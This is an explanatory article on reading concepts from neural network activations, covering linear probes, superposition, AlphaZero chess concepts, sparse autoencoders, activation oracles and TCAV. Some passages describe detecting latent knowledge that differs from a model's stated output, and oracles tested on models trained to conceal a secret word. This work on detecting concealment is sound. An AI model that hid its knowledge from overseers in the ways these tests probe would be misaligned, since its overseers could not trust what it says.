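# Probing Neural Networks for Concepts and Latent Knowledge, and Comparing Their Representations

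## What activations are and how concepts can be read in them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from these activations, such as whether a photograph shows stripes, without changing the network itself. Related methods search a language model's activations for what the model represents as true, which may differ from what it writes. Similarity measures score how alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs. All of these methods treat each list of activations as a point in a space with many dimensions, and many assume that a concept, meaning a property that people can name and label, corresponds to a direction in that space.

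### How a network computes activations

A network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines networks including ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. As the image passes through the layers, the grid shrinks from 28 by 28 cells to 14 by 14 and then 7 by 7, while the number of channels (values per cell) grows from 512 to 1,024 and then 2,048. The final layer turns the last of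 these activations into a probability for each class, such as "zebra" or "tabby cat". The 7-by-7 grid still holds 100,352 numbers, so Alain and Bengio collapsed each channel to a single number, leaving a vector of 2,048 numbers for each photograph.

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a series of blocks, each with two layers. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all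 the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last token's vector with a stored vector for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation in a language model is identified by its layer and its token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 20-token sentence gives 1,920 residual-stream vectors, one per token at each layer. Researchers often use the vector at the last token, because attention can bring information from the whole sentence to that position.

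### The activation matrix and what one can compute from it

The activation matrix *X* contains the activations for *n* inputs, with one row per input and one column for each of the *d* dimensions. The table shows an example for four photographs and an imaginary layer with only two dimensions.

| Photograph | Activation | After centering | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, 1) |
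|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in sun | (8, 3) | (3, 1) | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Zebra in shade | (2, 3) | (−3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Horse in sun | (8, 1) | (3, −1) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Horse in shade | (2, 1) | (−3, −1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

*Centering* subtracts each column's mean, here 5 and 2, so that the activations spread around zero. This changes the angles between them. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the zebra in sun and the horse in shade, it is 0.99 before centering and −1 after. The two photographs differ in both respects that this layer records, but before centering the shared offset of (5, 2) makes their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

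A *direction* is a vector whose length we ignore. The *dot product* of an activation with a direction multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so the dot product of (8, 3) with (1, 1) is 8 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 11. A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation with a direction and adds a constant. With the direction (0, 1) and the constant −2, it gives +1 for both zebras and −1 for both horses.

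The first *principal component* is the direction along which the centered activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it. In the example, the variance is 9 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), so the first principal component is (1, 0), which accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. This component separates sun from shade but carries no information about stripes.

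*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks examples of a concept above other examples. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Two zebras and two horses make four zebra-horse pairs. Along (0, 1) the zebra scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. Along (1, 1) it scores higher in three, since the shaded zebra scores 5 and the sunlit horse 9, so the AUROC is 0.75. Along (1, 0) the zebra scores higher in one pair, lower in one and the same in two, which gives 0.5, or chance level. Along (0, −1) the perfect ranking is reversed, so the AUROC is 0.

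### The linear representation hypothesis

The table was constructed so that stripes have a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical conjecture that trained networks also represent many concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularized the term in machine learning, writes an activation as a sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is the direction of one feature of the input and each *x* is the strength with which that feature is present. The network can compute the strength of "striped" from the pixels in any nonlinear way, but the activation must depend linearly on that strength. The paper's main argument for expecting this is that layers consist mostly of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer computes a dot product, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas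 other formats would need several layers to decode.

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". How often such analogies hold depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

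"Linear" also has several meanings, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired examples ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") all point in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without changing others. At the end of a language model, the first sense implies the second. The model's probability for a word is proportional to the exponential of *h* · *u*(word), where *h* is the final activation and *u*(word) is the word's stored output vector, so the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)). If the differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, one direction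 predicts gender for every pair, up to a scale factor. In Meta's LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found such shared directions for a range of concepts, including gender and the choice between English and French.

This derivation covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues observe that in most experiments, concepts are easiest to read and change with linear methods in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this.

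Even at the final layer, the geometry is partly a matter of convention. If the four activations in the table came from the end of a language model, we could multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by 10 without changing any dot product between the two, or any prediction. The variance along the second axis would rise from 1 to 100, and the first principal component would switch from sunlight to stripes. The average difference between zebras and horses would grow from (0, 2) to (0, 20), while a probe would have to shrink from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1) to give the same scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from such cases that a displacement between activations and the weights of a probe are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as *d* numbers,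 and that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims rather than one. Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose a measure of angle that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, perpendicular. This is weaker evidence that the measure captures meaning than it seems, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, a point that Lee and colleagues take from later work.

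A concept can be linearly separable and still lack one consistent direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this distinction for image models, where a probe may sort the examples correctly even though changing the concept moves the activation in different directions for different inputs. Some concepts do not fit on a line. The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which no single axis can reproduce. Such examples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as an exception.

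Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. Experiments on a network trained on Othello moves show how much the choice of concept matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones using the network's activations reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Someone who had tried only the first labels would have concluded that the network does not represent the board linearly.

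### Why single neurons are often the wrong place to look

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. Some neurons stand for a single concept, such as several in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many others are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues regard neurons that stand for a single concept as rare in large language models.

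In some parts of a network, the individual coordinates have no special meaning. If we rotated a transformer's whole residual stream and adjusted the weight matrices that read from it and add to it, the model would behave identically. If we rotated the example in the table by 45 degrees, both columns would become mixtures of stripes and sunlight, but the stripe direction would be as easy to read as before. Coordinates do matter inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

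Even there, features often fail to line up with individual neurons. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a very small network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a dot product of about 0.31, so one active feature makes each neighbour appear 31 per cent active. Adding a negative constant and then applying a ReLU removes an error of that size. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active at once, the error doubles to 0.62 and this step fails, so superposition is useful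 only when that rarely happens.

Room for superposition grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because a space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* perpendicular directions but a number of almost perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to large ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result showing that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features.

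In each case, someone looking for a concept should read the whole layer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews work on image networks in which a weighted combination of channels represented a concept better than any single channel did.

### Three questions about activation matrices

Suppose first that people have labelled each of the *n* inputs with a one or a zero, giving a column *y* alongside *X*. Probing tests whether a simple function of the rows of *X* can predict *y*, including for inputs that were not used to fit it. The difficulty is working out what accurate predictions prove about the network.

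If the inputs are statements and we have no labels *y*, we can still ask whether *X* alone contains a division of its rows that matches true and false. An answer would be useful where nobody can supply reliable labels, or where a model's output might differ from its latent knowledge, the information it represents internally but need not express. But the most prominent division may not be the one we want. In the table, for example, it is between sun and shade. A method without labels therefore needs some further property that distinguishes truth from everything else that varies.

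The third question is how similar *X* is to a second matrix, *Y*, from another network that processed the same inputs. The rows of *Y* match those of *X*, but the columns do not, because the second network may have a different number of dimensions and its third neuron has no particular connection with the third neuron of the first. One way to compare the matrices is to compare the relations between inputs in each. In the table, the two zebras are 6 apart and the two sunlit animals are 2 apart, and rotating or reordering the columns does not change these distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), now a common measure, also compares patterns of similarity between inputs.

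Neuroscientists faced the third question before machine-learning researchers did, because there is no known matching between recording sites in a brain and units of a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed making a table for each brain or model of how much its responses differ between every pair of stimuli, then comparing the tables instead of the responses. They tried this on brain scans of people viewing objects and on a range of computational models. Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes under that name, and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On ResNet-50, their probes misclassified 99 per cent of validation images from the raw pixels, 77 per cent about halfway through the network and 31 per cent at its last block. No layer can add information about the class that the pixels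 lacked, so the falling error measures how far the network has rearranged the information into a form that a linear function can use.

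## Training a probe to read a concept from activations

Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes that the network had learned to predict. The same procedure works for any concept that people can label in examples, including one the network was not explicitly trained to predict.

### The recipe

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the concept "snake" in ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design as ResNet-50. Their labelled inputs were photographs from ImageNet's 17 snake classes and an equal number of randomly chosen photographs of other things, with 4,374 images for fitting a probe and 170 for testing it. They ran the images through the network with its weights frozen, fitted a linear probe to one layer's activations, and repeated the procedure at other layers. Each probe's accuracy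 on the test images measured how easily a linear function can read "snake" at that layer.

With a language model, one must also choose which token's activations to probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used the last token of each text, because by then the model has processed everything that might be relevant to the label. Recording the activations once and storing them saves time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50 but read 6,000 stored activations per second from a disk.

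Researchers must test a probe on inputs that they did not use to train or tune it. In a space of *d* dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate up to *d* + 1 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. With 1,000 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, it could score 100 per cent on those examples even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore hold back a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for measuring the final probe's accuracy. They also need controls and interventions to establish that the network uses the concept, because even high test accuracy does not prove this.

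### Three formulas for the direction

A linear probe scores an activation *x* as *w* · *x* + *b* and predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive. The usual methods differ in how they choose the direction *w*.

*Logistic regression* turns the score into a probability,

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · *x* − *b*)),

and chooses *w* and *b* to minimize

−(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))] + λ‖*w*‖²,

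where *y*ᵢ is 1 if example *i* has the concept and 0 if it does not. The sum is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The last term penalizes large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidents of the training set, and λ sets its strength. This function is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fitting procedure could get stuck.

The *difference of class means* needs no fitting procedure. If μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, then

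*w* = μ₊ − μ₋ and *b* = −*w* · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2,

which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. The formula ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages, and in which directions.

A *covariance-corrected* difference of means takes the scatter into account:

*w* = *S*⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), with *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ,

where μᵢ is the average of the class to which example *i* belongs. The matrix *S* is the within-class covariance. It records how much each pair of dimensions varies together among examples with the same label, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which such examples differ widely. Statisticians call this method Fisher's linear discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions *S* has no inverse, so in practice one adds a small number to each entry on its diagonal.

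### Reading a concept and shifting it

These formulas can give different directions even for four examples in two dimensions. Suppose that another imaginary layer gives the zebras and horses of the previous section these activations:

| Photograph | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in sun | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Zebra in shade | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Horse in sun | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
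| Horse in shade | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The zebra activations average (1, 0) and the horse activations average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). With the threshold at zero, this direction classifies only two of the four photographs correctly, while (1, −1) classifies all four correctly.

A good probe needs a weight on the second coordinate, even though stripes have no effect there, because sunlight affects both coordinates. Stripes add (1, 0) and their absence subtracts it, while sun adds (2, 2) and shade subtracts it. The first coordinate therefore mixes stripes with a larger contribution from sunlight, and the second contains only sunlight. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves only the contribution from stripes.

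The covariance correction produces this weight. All four entries of *S* are 4, and *S* has no inverse because photographs of the same animal do not vary along (1, −1). Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry gives a direction proportional to (4.1, −4), which classifies all four photographs correctly. Logistic regression with a weak penalty gives nearly the same answer.

Yet adding (2, 0) turns each horse into the zebra in the same light, moving (1, 2) to (3, 2) and (−3, −2) to (−1, −2). If we instead moved the sunlit horse along (1, −1) until it had a zebra's score, it would land at (2, 1), where there is no photograph, and its sunlight value would fall from 2 to 1. So the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction along which the network shifts it.

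Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw the same distinction, between the normal vector of a separating boundary and the direction that moves activations from one value of a feature to the other. The two directions coincide in the ideal case, where other features lie at right angles to the concept. Measuring a direction's classification accuracy tests it as a normal vector, while adding it to activations tests it as a translation.

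The difference of means recovered the translation here only because half of each class was in the sun. If three-quarters of the zebras but only one-quarter of the horses had been in the sun, the difference would have been (4, 2), a mixture of stripes and sunlight. Finding the direction of shift therefore requires balancing the examples for other features, or using pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept.

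### Accuracy from layer to layer

Alain and Bengio's probes had to choose among many classes, so they used logistic regression with one weight vector per class. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption as depth increased. It rose only once between blocks, from 76 to 77 per cent, at a point where the grid shrinks. Alain and Bengio found a similarly smooth improvement in Inception v3, another image classifier. Some of its layers have more than 400,000 activations, so they gave each probe a random selection of 1,000. The regularity surprised them because training requires linear separability only at the final layer.

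However, an improvement over the input does not always come from training the network. Alain and Bengio also tested a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it. Probes on the raw pixels misclassified 8 per cent of the test images, while probes on activations from the random layers misclassified as few as 2 per cent. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU. Random non-linear functions of the pixels give a linear probe features it could not compute itself, so an untrained copy of a network is a better baseline than the input alone.

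Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in a network's final accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but probes showed no useful signal in the bypassed layers.

Konz and colleagues likewise found that accuracy for "snake" increased with depth, but snakes were among the classes their network was trained to recognize. Their other concept was an abrupt transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background. Probes detected it most accurately in the middle layers and less accurately near the output. The test set for this concept had only 20 images, so each image changed a probe's accuracy by five percentage points, but the pattern held on average over five networks. The pattern also fits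 earlier work that found neurons for this kind of transition in the middle layers of an image classifier. A steady rise in accuracy with depth may therefore be typical of the labels a network is trained to predict, rather than of concepts in general.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so it is not surprising that they represent human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never trained on human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the system's network still came to represent concepts that human players use.

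Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written formula that scores features of a position, such as material, mobility and king safety, and combines the scores into a total. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games, removed duplicates, and used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions contained the concept.

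AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each of which produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives most weights to zero, so each probe relied on a small share of the activations. For concepts with numerical values they measured

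*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the true value for a position, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw input and to random target values. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same throughout, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network.

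Probes for Stockfish's total score did poorly during AlphaZero's first 16,000 training steps. By step 64,000, *r*² exceeded 0.75 for activations after ten blocks, and it levelled off around step 128,000. Probes began to detect many other concepts around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

The probe's accuracy at detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the 20 blocks. This suggests that the network itself computes some consequences of the opponent's next move, before AlphaZero's separate search procedure examines possible continuations. In contrast, threats, the difference in piece counts and material imbalance were easiest to read from an early block of the trained network and much harder to read from later ones. The later blocks may discard this information after using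 it or encode it non-linearly, and a linear probe cannot distinguish these possibilities.

McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because the program extends its search through exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take these captures into account.

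A probe can score low even when the network represents the concept perfectly. Suppose that one channel marks the square of any queen that White can capture. A probe limited to a few weights would cover only the squares where such queens appear most often. This may be one reason why concepts involving pawns scored especially low, since there are many pawns on the board. There is also no *r*² threshold above which a concept counts as represented. McGrath and colleagues put more trust in sharp increases between layers or training steps than in any single score.

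### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can miss a concept that depends on a combination of features. For example, the concept "both coordinates have the same sign" might have positive examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes, and both have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction. A multilayer perceptron with two hidden neurons can separate them. One neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and the other computes ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂). Their sum is 2 for both positive examples and 0 for both negative ones.

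Non-linear probes can therefore find information that linear probes miss. Applied to AlphaZero's later blocks, they might show whether the information about threats was still there. But their loss function is not convex, so different starting weights can produce different probes, which is why Alain and Bengio considered multi-layer probes premature. Non-linear probes also do not provide a single direction to add to activations or compare with other directions.

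The more serious problem is that a flexible probe may compute the concept itself. A sufficiently powerful one could recognize a zebra from the raw pixels alone. McGrath and colleagues chose linear probes partly to avoid this. A linear probe's success is stronger evidence that the network computed the concept, although its failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing. If a non-linear probe does much better, its accuracy alone does not show whether the network uses a non-linear code or the probe has done more of the computation.

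### Sparse autoencoders

All these probes require someone to name the concept in advance, so McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts on their list. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without such a list. It kept those that another AI system could learn and that did not appear in human games, then tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them.

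For language models, the best-known method without a concept list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that converts an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, called latents, and then reconstructs the activation from them:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *e*), *x̂* = *Dz* + *f*.

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *e* and *f* to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping nearly all latents at zero. Each activation thus becomes a sum of a few columns of *D*, each of which is a direction. Researchers hope that if the network stores features in superposition, these columns correspond to individual features. People or language models then label each latent from the texts on which it is most active.

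Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs isolate real concepts, probes trained on SAE latents should perform better, especially when training data are poor. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and ran the texts through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with ones trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

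To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they selected the best ordinary method for each dataset on validation data and then recorded its AUROC on test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data. Where wrong labels or a change in the type of input made validation data unreliable, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

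The comparison also shows that a weak baseline can mislead. On 19.6 per cent of datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the ordinary probes use the whole text too. They trained a vector *q* that gives each token a weight proportional to exp(*x* · *q*), and averaged the tokens' scores *x* · *v* with these weights. Against these stronger probes, the SAE probes won on 8.7 per cent of datasets.

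SAE latents did help the researchers find errors in the datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, the most useful latents responded to punctuation, and the researchers then discovered that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression revealed the same flaw. On a set of sentences labelled for grammar, however, a single latent outperformed logistic regression on the examples that three language models classified as mislabelled.

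These results cover SAE designs published up to December 2024 and concepts that have labelled examples. For these concepts, the study gives little reason to prefer an SAE to a plain probe. However, the main attraction of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Another approach uses questions in ordinary language instead of a list of concepts. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, a task they named LatentQA. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the training data consist of activations, questions and answers. The correct answers are known because the activations come from prompts written to contain a particular attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.

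Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to about a million examples. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. After its second layer, the researchers add the activation *v* they want to examine to the placeholder's own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

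The added vector has the same length as *h*, so only the direction of *v* matters. The training included answering questions about prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting words before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, although the models could answer more than 80 per cent of direct questions.

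An oracle might reconstruct the input text from an activation and answer from that text, which is called *text inversion*. We could then learn just as much by reading the input ourselves. Such tests rule out text inversion as the explanation for a correct answer, because the secret word never appears in the text.

Oracles also give wrong answers with no sign of doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that single answers on the secret-word task were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. Some apparent failures came from how the answers were scored. On a test for flattery, an oracle was 50 per cent accurate because it tended to answer "no", but its preference for "yes" over "no" separated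 the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from several layers at once. This made its answers more specific but, in their judgement, made the oracle only marginally more capable. When they trained oracles further for narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. Specialized training can even do harm. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

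Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no specific questions. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, which takes the place of an SAE's latents. In the version that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses as its baseline, training begins with a supervised stage. The two models are then trained jointly, and the describing model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction has a smaller squared error.

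Text inversion cannot explain everything in these descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generated them for copies of four models, with each copy trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, and the same text produced different words depending on which copy processed it.

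A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without explaining it well. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a system built by Chalnev wrote descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

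## Concept activation vectors and the effect of a concept on the output

A probe can show that one layer of an image classifier contains information about stripes, but the later layers may not use it to compute the score for "zebra". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a class score changes when an activation moves slightly in a concept's direction.

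### How TCAV works

The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. The concept need not be one of the network's classes. For one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of activations and points towards the concept side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.

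The next step brings in the later layers. Let *a* be the activation for an image, and *h*(*a*) the score that the later layers compute from it for one class, before the network turns scores into probabilities. The derivative of the score along the CAV is

*S* = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where the gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the activation. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), *S* is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the class score by about 0.01.

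The user computes *S* for many images of the class. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which *S* is positive, so a score near 1 means that moving towards the concept nearly always raises the class score.

### Five zebra images

Suppose that five photographs of zebras have these derivatives for the class "zebra":

| Image | Derivative along "striped" | Derivative along "grassy" |
|---|---|---|
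| 1 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.58 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive in each column, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 0.8. But the average derivative is 1.7 for "striped" and −0.3 for "grassy". The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, but Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that includes their sizes. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) averages the derivatives.

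Because the score ignores the sizes of the derivatives, it is also unstable for concepts that hardly affect the output. If a slightly different CAV lowered the first four "grassy" derivatives by 0.04, all four would become negative and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding example images does not fix this. The CAV becomes more stable as the number of images grows, but when the true derivative is zero, the estimated derivative is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

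They replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, the average vote is 0.84 for "striped" and 0.42 for "grassy", and the small change in the CAV lowers the "grassy" average only to 0.41. As α increases, the average approaches the original TCAV score.

### Testing whether a score is due to chance

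Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the concept images and retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random images each time. They use a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test eliminated the concept "dotted" at a layer where some CAVs had produced a high score for zebras. Later users often compare the scores with those from CAVs trained to separate two random sets.

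Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found the *t*-test far too lenient. They paired seemingly unrelated concepts and classes, colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark", and TCAV showed a significant effect at every layer they tested. Their revised method, RCAV, uses a permutation test. It shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a CAV on each shuffled version, and counts how often the resulting score is as extreme as the score from the true labels. The scores from shuffled labels vary more than the *t*-test assumes.

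After correction for multiple tests, RCAV gave no false positives on either class. The permutation test accounts for most of the improvement. Before the correction, RCAV's false-positive rate for sharks was 13 per cent with this test and 93 per cent with the *t*-test. However, nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognizes sharks.

### Kim and colleagues' experiments

On GoogLeNet and Inception v3, TCAV gave high scores to "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "arms" for dumbbells. The dumbbell result agreed with earlier work in which images generated to activate the dumbbell class also showed an arm. TCAV also linked "female" to aprons and one racial group to ping-pong balls. These results are plausible, but the researchers had no independent way to check them.

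To check TCAV's scores, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions always named the right class for one network, while random words replaced some or all of the correct captions for the others. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to see how much it relied on the picture. Accuracy on cabs stayed high in all four networks, so they relied mainly on the picture for that class, and TCAV also scored the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the training captions became less reliable.

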